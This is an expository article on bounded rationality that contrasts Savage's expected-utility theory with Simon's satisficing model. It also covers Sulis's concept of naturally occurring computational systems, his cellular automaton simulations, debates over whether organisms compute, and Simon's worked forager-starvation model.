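# Naturally occurring computational systems: agents that settle for good enough in order to survive

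## The utility maximiser and the satisficing alternative

A naturally occurring computational system is an organism, or a colony of organisms, that processes information in order to survive in a changing world. The term comes from William Sulis, a researcher on complex systems and collective intelligence. Examples include a bacterium swimming towards food and an ant colony looking for a new nest. Both act without knowing some of the options, outcomes or probabilities that matter to the choice. They usually also lack the time to compare every option, so they settle for something good enough to keep them alive.

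Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, has mostly worked with optimisers, agents that pick the available option with the highest value on some measure. In the 1950s the American political scientist Herbert Simon proposed that real organisms choose more simply, by taking an option that meets a set standard rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

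### Expected utility

The classical model has three parts, which are acts, states of the world and outcomes. Savage (1972) introduced them in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can choose among three acts: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The state of the world is whether the egg is good or rotten, which the cook does not control. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl wastes the five good eggs and leaves no omelet, while breaking it into the saucer leaves a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. Formally, an act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

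To choose between acts, the agent needs two sets of numbers. A probability measures how likely each state is, and a utility measures how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

A utility maximiser chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a worked example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

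| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the values were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the walker would rank the outcomes as before but should leave the umbrella, because taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The spacing between the values makes the difference. Carrying the umbrella was halfway up the scale from the worst outcome to the best, and now it is a third of the way up. Taking it is better only if the chance of a dry day is below that fraction, and 0.4 is below a half but above a third.

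A maximiser of expected utility therefore needs to know how far apart outcomes are, as well as how they rank. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these distances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. At some odds, a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam will seem to this person exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If those odds give Cardiff a three-quarters chance, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.

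Von Neumann and Morgenstern then proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit such a scale if and only if they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity). Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them (independence). Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given. He proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a utility function and a unique set of probabilities both derived from those preferences.

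Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that the agent in these proofs chooses "as though" maximising utility. The proofs do not show how it reaches its choices, and it may never calculate at all. They also do not show that its probabilities are right. Savage's axioms require only consistency, so a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on that feeling can satisfy them as well as a player who knows the odds. An organism that was perfectly consistent but badly wrong about where food lay would still starve.

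### What the maximiser must already have

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 paper that set out his alternative, Simon listed what the classical rule requires of "the choosing organism". It must be able to say exactly what each possible outcome would be, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. It must rank all outcomes in one consistent order. It must know which outcome each act will bring, or at least attach a definite probability to each possible outcome. To be sure of choosing the best act, it must know of every available act.

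Some philosophers doubt that even an ideal agent needs a complete order of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, outcomes that seem hard to compare. Many theorists hold that rationality constrains the comparisons a person makes but does not require the person to compare everything. Transitivity has firmer support, partly because of "money pumps", series of trades in which an agent with circular preferences pays to end up where it began.

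The theory also assumes that the ideal agent's calculations take no time or machinery. Savage noted that a perfectly logical person could not be uncertain about any mathematical question that a proof can decide. Such a person could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Real agents fall far short of this, which matters even in problems that are simple to state. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon gave the example of a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A finite search will find the best route, but twenty cities already allow about 60 million billion different tours. Mathematicians have since found methods that solve far larger cases without checking every tour, but these methods still take time and machinery.

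None of this refutes expected utility as a standard. Savage offered his axioms mainly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to find contradictions among one's beliefs, and people's failure to be logical is no argument against logic. Simon instead distinguished two kinds of rationality. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. He argued that there is little point in prescribing the substantively rational answer if no procedure can reach it with acceptable effort. An agent in that position needs a way to tell good procedures from bad ones, which a definition of the best outcome does not provide.

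### Small worlds and large ones

The economist Frank Knight distinguished choice under risk, where the probabilities are given, from choice under uncertainty, where they are not. A casino is the standard case of risk. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit faces uncertainty. She may have weather records for the region, but she has to judge how well they apply to this mountain on this day. Savage's theorem applies to her choice because the probabilities it uses are her own degrees of belief.

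A utility maximiser must be able to list what might happen. Savage showed how to include simple ignorance in that list. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet can split the egg's two states, good and rotten, into four, according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This works as long as the cook can name what he does not know, but it does not help when a possibility has never occurred to him, a condition that decision theorists call unawareness.

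Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to everything at once. He illustrated this with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the extreme, looking before you leap would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in every state the world might be in, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People can instead carve out a small world, a simplified problem that leaves out most distinctions, and look before they leap inside it. He admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing such a world and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

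Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer of tin cans, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with a manufacturer of aircraft flight controls, who cannot make such a claim because the aircraft will meet conditions that are too complex and uncertain.

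A small world can also mislead an agent that reasons perfectly within it. In Savage's example, a man called Jones is thinking of buying a convertible. In the small world, "has a convertible" is a fixed prize. In the larger world, the car's worth depends on things Jones does not know, such as whether he will get a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose he thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely, and the car is worth 3 units to him in the sun and 1 in the rain. He will then much prefer a ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny to one that wins it if it is wet. An observer who treated the car as a fixed prize and used Savage's formula to infer Jones's beliefs from such bets would conclude that he thinks sun 75% likely. Jones's preferences can therefore satisfy every axiom inside the small world and still yield the wrong probabilities. Savage thought people would rarely make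 this mistake, but he could find no practical test for it and took that as a reason for caution.

Binmore retells a story that helps show why smallness matters so much. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised pairs of lotteries in which many people's choices break the independence condition. Savage's own answers were inconsistent, so he revised them until they fitted. Binmore thinks the theory depends on this kind of revision, in which the agent tests its gut feelings against every piece of news it might receive and adjusts them until they agree. To do this, the agent must be able to consider all the possible news in advance. In a large world, something will happen that has implications the agent never explored. It would then be foolish not to think again, and doing so may reverse the agent's view of which of two old possibilities was more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula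 for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does not allow such a reversal when the news leaves both possibilities fully open.

Defenders of the classical approach can reply, in part, that an agent that suspects there are things it has not thought of can add a catch-all state, "something else happens", and give it a probability and a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proposals to base those numbers on how often the agent has met with surprises before, and some philosophers see no difference in kind between this and ordinary guesswork about the future. The reply seems fair and keeps the form of the theory, but the agent's choices now depend heavily on the numbers for the catch-all, which the axioms do not help to find.

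### Simon's alternative

Simon set out to replace the global rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power "actually possessed by organisms, including man". He remarked that part of what we call an agent's environment may lie inside its own skin. An animal's computing power limits its options, just as its running speed does. The paper is now the founding text on "bounded rationality", although Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the phrase does not occur in it.

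His first simplification concerns the payoff. Instead of being placed on a finely graded utility scale, outcomes take only two values, satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0), or three, as with a win, a draw and a loss in chess (1, 0 and −1). Someone selling a house, for example, may regard any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. That $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level, the standard that an option must meet for the agent to accept it.

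The two-valued payoff treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon gave two defences. First, sellers often can't compare offers, because they arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can only decide whether the current offer is good enough. Second, if extra money matters less and less above a certain point, a single-step scale may be a reasonable approximation to the true one.

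With payoffs this simple, the agent can choose without any probabilities. It picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an act whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. It needs to study only the part of the problem that bears on those outcomes. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions in chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions. The saving depends on enough of the winning positions in chess being recognisable as such. The shortcut saves much less where good outcomes are hard to tell from bad ones.

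Next, the agent examines its options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who sees a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also mates. For the house seller, the options come in the order that buyers turn up. Elsewhere, the order can decide the outcome, and Simon conceded that he had no theory to predict that order.

A fixed aspiration level could leave the agent with nothing to accept, or with far too much. In Simon's model, the level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when search is hard, until at least one option qualifies but not many do. Simon called this principle "vague" and left its exact form open. He also suggested that the agent could keep its aspiration level and widen the set of options it considers. The more an organism relies on widening the search, the more persistent it is. To work out the best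 degree of persistence, it would need to know what resources further search would take, which in Simon's view it generally does not.

In Simon's house-selling example, a seller who knew the probability of every future offer could compute an optimal acceptance price for each day, but that takes nearly complete information about the market. Simon's seller instead sets a price at which the house is certain to sell if all else fails, starts by asking for a good deal more, and watches the offers that come in. Suppose she starts at $18,000 and gets offers of $13,500, then $14,000, then $14,800. She lowers her standard to $15,000 and sells when someone offers $15,400. She will never know whether a buyer would have offered $17,000 a week later, but she didn't need to estimate the chance of that to make her decision.

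Simon's last simplification, and the most important for living things, was to allow a separate standard for each need. The classical agent instead puts everything it cares about on a single scale, so enough of one good makes up for a lack of another. Under Simon's rule, an option is acceptable when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where Vᵢ measures how well the option meets need i and kᵢ is the standard for that need. His example was someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. A job that fails on climate is rejected even if it pays double, so the person never has to decide how many dollars a mild winter is worth. The same rule suits an animal that needs both food and water, since no surplus of one will replace the other. A year later, Simon modelled an imaginary forager along these lines.

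Simon claimed little evidence for the model beyond "casual empiricism", and he left open how often people choose this way. The model also keeps more of the classical theory than its reputation suggests, because it guarantees a satisfactory outcome only if the agent has foreseen everything the act might lead to. An unforeseen outcome can therefore harm a satisficer as well as an optimiser. Simon noted that an agent may learn what an option brings by trying it, as people learn how much they like cheese by eating some, but this is safe only where the agent could survive a bad result.

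Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing is typically inferior to optimising under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Simon described an experiment that, though not on satisficing itself, shows how much accuracy people can lose by departing from the best rule. Subjects predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which one symbol appears 70% of the time. Always guessing that symbol is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it occurs, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Looking for a pattern is a mistake in this experiment, but it could help where sequences often do have patterns.

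### Robustness, resilience and adaptability

A rule with a high average payoff can still kill an animal in a bad week, so average payoff is only part of what matters to an organism. Three other terms describe how a system copes with adverse conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep working despite a disturbance. Resilience is the ability to recover after a disturbance has impaired the system. Adaptability is the ability of a system to change its own rules or settings when conditions change.

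A woman who commutes by train must be at work by nine. She catches a train that gets her there at half past eight, which makes her routine robust to a twenty-minute delay, though she gives up half an hour every ordinary day. One morning a storm closes the line and she misses work, but she is resilient: she is back on time the next day and clears the backlog by evening. Then the railway withdraws her train for good. She is adaptable if she works out a new route by bus, but not if she keeps going to the platform at the old time, however well her half-hour margin worked under the old timetable.

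## What a naturally occurring computational system is

A naturally occurring computational system is a kind of system, not a way of choosing like satisficing, so the term needs a test for what it includes. In *Naturally occurring computational systems*, Sulis (1994) proposed the concept as a unifying idea for the life and social sciences, and as a way to judge whether a theory, model or simulation is relevant to them. The abstract lists five kinds of constraint: material, environmental, developmental, hierarchical and dynamical. It does not define them, though the words suggest a system that has a body, lives somewhere, grows, has parts at several levels and changes over time. McMaster University, where Sulis works, dates the article to March 1994, although some citations give 1993.

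### The migratory bird

In *Transients as the Basis for Information Flow in Complex Adaptive Systems*, Sulis (2019) gave a fuller definition to separate living systems from the idealised ones in formal theories of information and computation. Those theories generally assume perfect knowledge and either unlimited resources or the best possible use of limited ones. Sulis's example is a migratory bird.

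A natural system's main goal is to survive, by whatever means suffice. A bird with many potential mates nearby may look for the best one by some measure, but when mates are scarce, it may accept the first it meets. In Simon's terms, its aspiration level falls when search gets harder. Under this definition, a natural system can optimise when that takes little effort, but its survival does not depend on optimising.

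A bird, for example, has to act with limited information and time. It hatches without knowing all the places and weather it will encounter, so it has to learn as it goes. When attacked, it has a fraction of a second to react, and any response that lets it escape is good enough.

A naturally occurring computational system has an active environment, which changes both on its own and in response to what the system does. For a bird, one breeding season differs from the next whatever it does, but it also changes its surroundings by building nests and eating the local food. Sulis adds that a natural system uses resources without necessarily concerning itself with how much is available. This is the least convincing item on his list, since a small bird that misjudges its winter food supply may die, though "necessarily" allows for such cases.

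The bird also changes as it replaces the matter in its body, grows and ages, and so does the set of states it could be in. Savage's agent chooses from a fixed list of acts, but a nestling gains new ones as it grows, such as flying. Sulis also requires that a natural system emerge from interactions among lesser parts, as a bird does from its cells and a colony from its insects. The system's behaviour is mostly not programmed in advance. Its parts produce each act afresh, and two acts that look alike from outside may come about in different ways inside.

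Agency is the most demanding item. Sulis writes that a natural system "possesses agency, interprets events, forms intentions, and acts". This is easy to accept for a bird, but he treats insect colonies as the prototype of the whole class, and it is not obvious what a colony's intention would be. His discussion of signals suggests a weaker sense of interpretation, in which a system interprets an event if it responds to it consistently and in a way that fits its needs.

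Sulis uses alarm signals in ants as an example. When a worker of *Acanthomyops claviger*, which lives underground, releases an alarm chemical, many nestmates rush to the spot with their mandibles ready. In *Lasius alienus*, which usually nests under rocks or in rotting wood, nearby workers scatter. The signal means alarm in both species, but each responds in a way that seems to suit where it lives. Sulis calls a signal's power to affect a system in a consistent and meaningful way its *salience*, which has little to do with the signal's physical strength. *Mathematics of a Process Algebra Inspired by Whitehead’s Process and Reality* (2024), a later review from the same laboratory, gives the example of a cat that sleeps through music and housework but comes at once when someone opens a tin of food.

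### Competence and performance

Sulis distinguishes a system's computational competence, which is its ability to carry out a given computation, from its computational performance, which is the process that carries it out. An ant colony and a person may both weigh several features of a new home and reach the same choice, so they share a competence. Their performance differs because the colony relies on hundreds of workers while the person uses one brain. Sulis thinks competence is more fundamental for natural systems, whereas much of the theory of computation has dealt with performance.

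To test competence, as Sulis (2016), in *Transient Induced Global Response Synchronization*, explains, an observer must specify four things in advance: the environment, the features of it that the observer will manipulate, the behaviours that will count as the right response, and the time allowed. Call the set of stimuli Q, the set of acceptable responses R and the set of possible starting histories Σ. If Δ stands for what the system does, it is competent when

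Δ(Σ, Q) ⊂ R

In words, every response to those stimuli, from any of those histories, is acceptable. R may be large. If Q is the set of ways a hawk might approach a bird and R is the set of movements that keep the bird alive, a clumsy escape counts as much as an elegant one. This is Simon's two-valued payoff in another notation, with R as the set of satisfactory outcomes.

The 2019 article allows for degrees of success, since real animals do not always get away. A system processes Q *weakly* if at least one history and one stimulus together lead to an acceptable response. It processes Q *effectively* if a whole range of histories and some range of the stimuli reliably lead to one, and *strongly* if some range of the stimuli leads to one whatever the history. It is *error free* when that range covers all of Q. A bird would process the problem strongly but with errors if it always escaped hawks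 coming from the front, however tired or hungry it was, but sometimes failed to escape those coming from behind.

Because the observer chooses Q and R, even a stone is competent to reach the ground if the observer lists "released from a window" as the stimulus and "on the ground within a minute" as the response. Competence alone therefore cannot identify natural systems, so the definition also needs survival and agency.

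### Responding to a sparse sample

An animal usually detects only part of what is happening around it, and its nerve cells are noisy. Sulis asked how such a system could still respond stably, and simulated a simple system receiving a small random sample of a pattern. He called the effect "transient induced global response synchronization". A transient here is a pattern that lasts for a limited time, like a honeybee's dance or a bird's escape.

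Most of the simulations use cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a ring of cells advances in steps, and each cell is in state 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 256 possible rules.

In the 2016 simulations, Sulis let one automaton of 100 cells run undisturbed for 450 steps and recorded every state. The record, a grid of 45,000 zeros and ones, served as the stimulus. He then chose a random sample of positions in the grid. A second automaton, which followed a different rule, started from a random state with a tenth of its cells set to 1. At each step, the program overwrote the cells included in the sample with their values from the stimulus, and the automaton then updated by its own rule. At the end, Sulis compared its whole history with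 the stimulus and with the histories of other automata that had received different samples.

The 2019 article reports that in a fairly wide range of systems, samples as small as 5% could produce responses that matched by as much as 95%. In a ring of 100 cells, a 5% sample overwrites about five cells per step. In some systems, a few cells continued to differ however long the stimulus lasted.

Some of this agreement comes from the overwriting itself, which forces cells to match. Sulis's original test ignored this. It counted two responses as synchronised if they differed at fewer than half as many positions as scrambled versions of them would. He later replaced it with a measure he called efficacy:

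E(p) = −P + H(0) − H(p)

The automaton receives a sample containing p percent of the pattern. H(0) is the percentage of positions at which its response differs from the template when it receives nothing, and H(p) is the same percentage when it receives the sample. Suppose an automaton's response differs from the template at 50% of positions without input and at 10% with a 5% sample. Its efficacy is −5 + 50 − 10 = 35. The sample directly set only 5% of the positions, so most of the improvement must have come from the way the cells interact.

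If overwriting had no effect beyond the cells it touches, a 20% sample would correct a fifth of the errors, reducing them from 50% to 40%, and the efficacy would be −20 + 50 − 40 = −10. The formula deducts the full 20% even though half of those cells would have matched anyway. The measure is therefore cautious, and a positive value is good evidence that the automaton is filling in part of the pattern.

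Sulis tried eight starting rules with five stimuli, making 40 pairings, in each of three types of automaton.

| Type of automaton | How its rules change | Pairings with a genuine effect |
|---|---|---|
| Driven | They stay fixed | 3 of 40 |
| Dispositional | When the stimulus sets a cell, the cell's rule changes to give that state whenever the same neighbourhood recurs | 28 of 40 |
| Cocktail party | A cell's rule changes to match what most cells with the same neighbourhood did | 21 of 40 |

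The figure for the cocktail party automaton rose to 36 when every run received the same sample positions. In these simulations the effect became common only when the rules could change, and 3 pairings out of 40 is not many, although Sulis calls the effect ubiquitous among complex systems. The dispositional type also has a fairly simple way to succeed, since its cells may in effect be learning the eight-entry rule of the automaton that produced the stimulus. Over 450 steps, a 5% sample sets each cell about 22 times, and each time it can rewrite one of only eight entries in that cell's rule. Learning the pattern would be much harder if it came from weather or a predator.

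Only some patterns produced the effect, and which ones did depended on the type of system. Some systems responded to highly symmetrical patterns and others to chaotic ones, and Sulis found no clear link between how disordered a pattern was and whether it produced the effect. When he presented a pattern, then random input, then the pattern again, the same response could return. Each system thus responded reliably to some patterns and not to others, which Sulis regards as a primitive form of salience. He describes this link between stimulus and response as "good enough" information processing, because the system responds to the whole pattern after receiving a small part of it.

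Physicists have found related behaviour in systems that have no goals, no bodies and nothing to lose. Bagnoli and Rechtman, in *Synchronization and Maximum Lyapunov Exponents of Cellular Automata*, ran two automata with the same rule from different starting states and, at each step, copied a random share of cells from one to the other. Above a certain share, the two became identical. That threshold was close to zero for rules that do not generate complex patterns, but *Control of cellular automata* (2012) reports a threshold of about 0.32 for one simple rule with three neighbours. These thresholds vary widely with the rule, and they do not contradict Sulis's 5% because they are for complete agreement between automata with the same rule.

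The simulations support only the claim that a system of many simple parts can respond consistently to a pattern it receives in fragments, even while its own rules are changing. They do not show that any animal or colony works this way. Sulis says that this needs further theory and evidence, and he suggests looking for the effect in insect colonies and nervous systems. The simulations also leave out survival. Responding consistently does not benefit an automaton, and it would harm a bird if the response were to fly towards hawks.

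### Whether organisms compute

The word "computational" in Sulis's term is open to dispute. A digital computer's designer decides in advance which voltages stand for which numbers, but nobody has done this for a bird. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a criterion that covers both cases. Let y be a state of some abstract computing machine, and let φ(y) be the set of physical states that stand for it. Let g describe how the machine's state changes between times t and t′, and f how the physical system changes. The physical system emulates the machine if, for every y,

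f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

An old mechanical odometer, which counts miles on numbered wheels, meets this condition. A wheel may sit slightly off centre and still stand for 7. After one more mile, it must be within the range of positions that stand for 8.

The criterion is too easy to meet. Wolpert and Korbel prove that a physical system able to run any program can count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how one reads its states. The translation from states to answers could also do the computation itself. For example, someone might claim that a rock finds the prime factors of a number, using a code that first factors the number and then assigns the answer to the rock. Wolpert and Korbel note that people usually rule this out, often without saying so, and that one way is to require that the translation be easy to compute. Even then, many readings may remain.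 Wolpert and Korbel class brains, single cells, insect colonies and human societies as "non-constructed computers", whose translation an observer has to infer or impose.

They add that a computation's value to a system may often matter more than which computation the system performs. In their model, an agent processes the information its memory holds about its surroundings and acts on the result, which changes its viability. Viability is the agent's ability to stay within the limits beyond which it dies or breaks down. They suggest measuring it by, for example, how much usable energy the agent can extract from its surroundings. This comes close to what Sulis needs. A stone's fall may count as a computation under some reading, but the result doesn't affect whether the stone continues to exist.

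Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that agency is fundamentally not computational. They start from Savage's large worlds, where there is no complete list of what might matter. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a goal, a set of possible moves and a space to search. Before an organism can use one, it must pick out the few relevant features of its situation. If it did so with another algorithm, that algorithm would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on without end. In their view, Simon's shortcuts do not solve this, because the agent must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right shortcut.

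Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance comes from the way organisms make themselves. A living cell produces the parts that keep it going, and those parts depend on the cell. Some things therefore help the cell continue and others threaten it. This gives it goals of its own, whereas a machine has only the purposes that someone else gave it.

The regress is a problem for an agent that has to work out everything from scratch, but organisms inherit some of the answers. A bacterium inherits receptors for certain chemicals, and natural selection settled which ones without the bacterium having to search. Jaeger and colleagues accept that inherited shortcuts exist but say that they work only in situations resembling past ones. That seems true, and organisms often fail for this reason, as when a moth circles a lamp. An algorithm with some built-in starting points could have the same partial ability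 to find what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues claim only that no algorithm could capture the process *completely*, and their comparison with Gödel's theorem, which says that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unproved, is an analogy and not a proof about organisms.

They also distinguish simulating a process from being one. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) make much the same distinction in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, using the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can describe the governor with equations and solve them on a computer, but most people would still say that the governor just follows its physical design and calculates nothing. For Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, calling a process computable means that someone could model it as a series of mechanical steps, not that it consists of such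 steps.

In this weaker sense, much of life looks computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that an organism must respond consistently or fall apart, and that algorithms describe consistent mechanisms. They still conjecture that living things may exploit something physical that no algorithm captures, with agency the most likely case. They see no point at which an organism could make a decision if each of its states follows mechanically from the one before. Anyone who thinks a decision can itself be mechanical will reject this step. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands concede that the non-computable part would have to be very small, since a larger one would destroy the organism's consistency. They also concede that nobody has shown physical processes to be undecidable in the way some mathematical problems are.

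In one example, researchers used artificial evolution to design electronic circuits directly on a chip, and the circuits steered robots well. They worked much worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same one, because they relied on peculiarities of the material. Attempts to reproduce their behaviour with an algorithm failed. A detailed enough simulation of the chip's physics might succeed, so this failure does not prove that the circuits did anything non-computable. The example illustrates an embodied agent, one whose body is part of how it solves its problems, so a description that leaves out the body may leave out part of the solution.

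Sulis's definition does not depend on how this dispute ends. It requires that a system's responses to signals help it survive, but the system need not run an algorithm. A bird would still qualify if Jaeger and colleagues were right about its agency. Their argument is a stronger objection to the simulations, because the programmer has already decided what the cells are, what states they can take and what counts as a stimulus, so the automaton never has to find out which parts of its world matter.

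### A thermostat, a virus and a firm

A thermostat computes by Wolpert and Korbel's criterion. The abstract machine has two states, heating on and heating off, and the designer has fixed which switch position stands for each. The thermostat also acts on surroundings that change by themselves, and it measures only their temperature. It is not a natural system, because people made it and because nothing it does affects its own survival. It can go on working for years after letting the pipes freeze. If an engineer built one that melted when the room overheated, its operation would matter to its survival, and Sulis's definition would exclude it mainly because it is artificial. Jaeger and colleagues would also exclude it because it could not make or repair its own parts.

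A virus occurs in nature, persists in a changing environment and alters the cells it infects. But a single particle depends on a host cell to make its components, so it fails the test of self-manufacture. It is harder to say whether it has agency in Sulis's sense. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe a school of thought that treats talk of a virus "looking for hosts" as an illusion, produced by the human habit of seeing purposes everywhere. Its proponents say the same of all organisms, so anyone who uses the argument to exclude viruses must explain why it does not also exclude bacteria. On the thinner reading of agency, a virus particle is a borderline case because it responds selectively, binding to some cells and not others, but has very few responses to select from.

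A firm behaves more like Sulis's bird. It works with incomplete information, often has to decide before it has compared every option, and changes the market it operates in. It also emerges from interactions among people and can outlast all its original staff. Sulis meant his concept to serve the social sciences as well as biology, so he would probably want to include at least some human groups. However, his 2019 definition contrasts natural systems with those that humans create artificially, and people usually found firms on purpose, with written rules. A firm's parts also depend on it less than a bird's cells depend on the bird, since employees can find other work if the firm closes. Survival is not always a firm's main goal either, since its owners may close a healthy business because the land under it is worth more.

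## Simon's imagined forager: survival without a utility function

Sulis's definition makes survival a natural system's main goal but leaves open how little an organism can know and still survive. Simon had taken up that question in 1956, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. In 1955 he had dealt mainly with the organism making the choice and had promised a sequel on its surroundings. In the sequel he imagined a forager that looks for food by a very simple rule, and calculated how likely it was to starve.

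### A maze with scattered meals

The forager lives in a maze of branching paths. A few branch points, scattered at random, hold a heap of food large enough for one meal, and the rest are bare. The forager can see a few moves ahead along every path. If it sees food, it goes there and eats. If it sees none, it takes any path and looks again. Four numbers describe its situation:

- p, the share of branch points that hold food
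- d, the number of paths leading on from each point
- v, the number of moves ahead the forager can see
- H, the number of moves it can make without eating before it starves

Suppose d and v are both 3. The forager then has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 points in view. When it moves, it commits itself to one of the three branches, and the only points it has not seen before are the 27 that have just appeared at the far edge. In general, each move reveals d^v new points. The chance that all of them are bare is (1 − p)^(d^v), so the chance that food comes into view on a given move is

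P = 1 − (1 − p)^(d^v)

Food at the far edge is v moves away. To reach it in time, the forager must spot it within H − v moves, and it starves if none of those moves reveals any:

chance of starving = (1 − P)^(H − v)

If food lies at 1% of points and the forager can go 14 moves without eating, its chance of starving depends heavily on how far it can see.

| Moves ahead it can see | New points per move | Moves in which to spot food | Chance of starving |
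|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 68% |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 34% |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 5% |
| 4 | 81 | 10 | 0.03% |

The product of the last two numbers in the exponent is the number of new points the forager inspects before it is too late. This is 27 × 11 = 297 if it sees three moves ahead and 810 if it sees four. To inspect 810 points while seeing only three moves ahead, it would have to last 33 moves without food instead of 14.

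The formula assumes that no food is in view at the start. A forager that has just eaten can see 39 points, and counting those lowers the 5% risk to about 3.4%. More importantly, the risk recurs with every meal, so a rule that seems good enough for one meal may not keep a forager alive over a lifetime. A forager that ran a 5% risk each time would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 meals, while one that saw four moves ahead would have a 97% chance.

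### What a cleverer forager could gain

A cleverer forager with the same eyesight would do little better in this maze. The food is scattered at random, so when none is in view, every path is equally promising. Reasoning helps only when the forager can see two heaps and could choose the one with more food beyond it.

A complete map would help much more. Starting with no food in view, a forager with a map would need about 4.5 moves on average to reach a meal and would almost never starve. Simon's forager, which sees three moves ahead, needs about 7.2. Nearly all of this difference comes from missing information, and very little from the simplicity of the rule.

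Simon's argument depends heavily on the food being scattered at random. His rule does well partly because the maze contains no pattern that a better rule could exploit. The shape of the maze also helps, since every move leads to new ground. On an open plain, a forager wandering at random would keep crossing its own tracks. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, illustrates how much fairly direct movement and good vision matter when food is rare.

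Simon later compared an agent's computing ability and the structure of its task to the two blades of a pair of scissors. In *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, Callebaut (2007) complains that critics of bounded rationality often overlook the structure of the task.

### Adding other needs

Simon then gave the forager further needs, such as water, each with its own store and time limit. It can meet them one at a time, starting with the most pressing. Because each need has its own standard, as in the 1955 model, Simon said that the forager requires no utility function and no rate for trading one need against another. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, later described two mechanisms that such an organism would need. One ends the pursuit of a goal once the organism has met it, so that no single need takes up all its attention. The other interrupts the organism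 when something urgent happens.

The forager needs spare time to do without trade-offs. Suppose water is as rare as food and lies at different points, and the forager looks for one at a time and ignores the other. If it sees four moves ahead, it spends eight of its 14 moves walking to the water and then the food, which leaves six for spotting both. Its chance of failing to eat in time rises from 0.03% to about 6%. If it sees only three moves ahead, the chance is about 40%. Remembering water it passed while looking for food would help, but each extra need still uses up some of its spare time.

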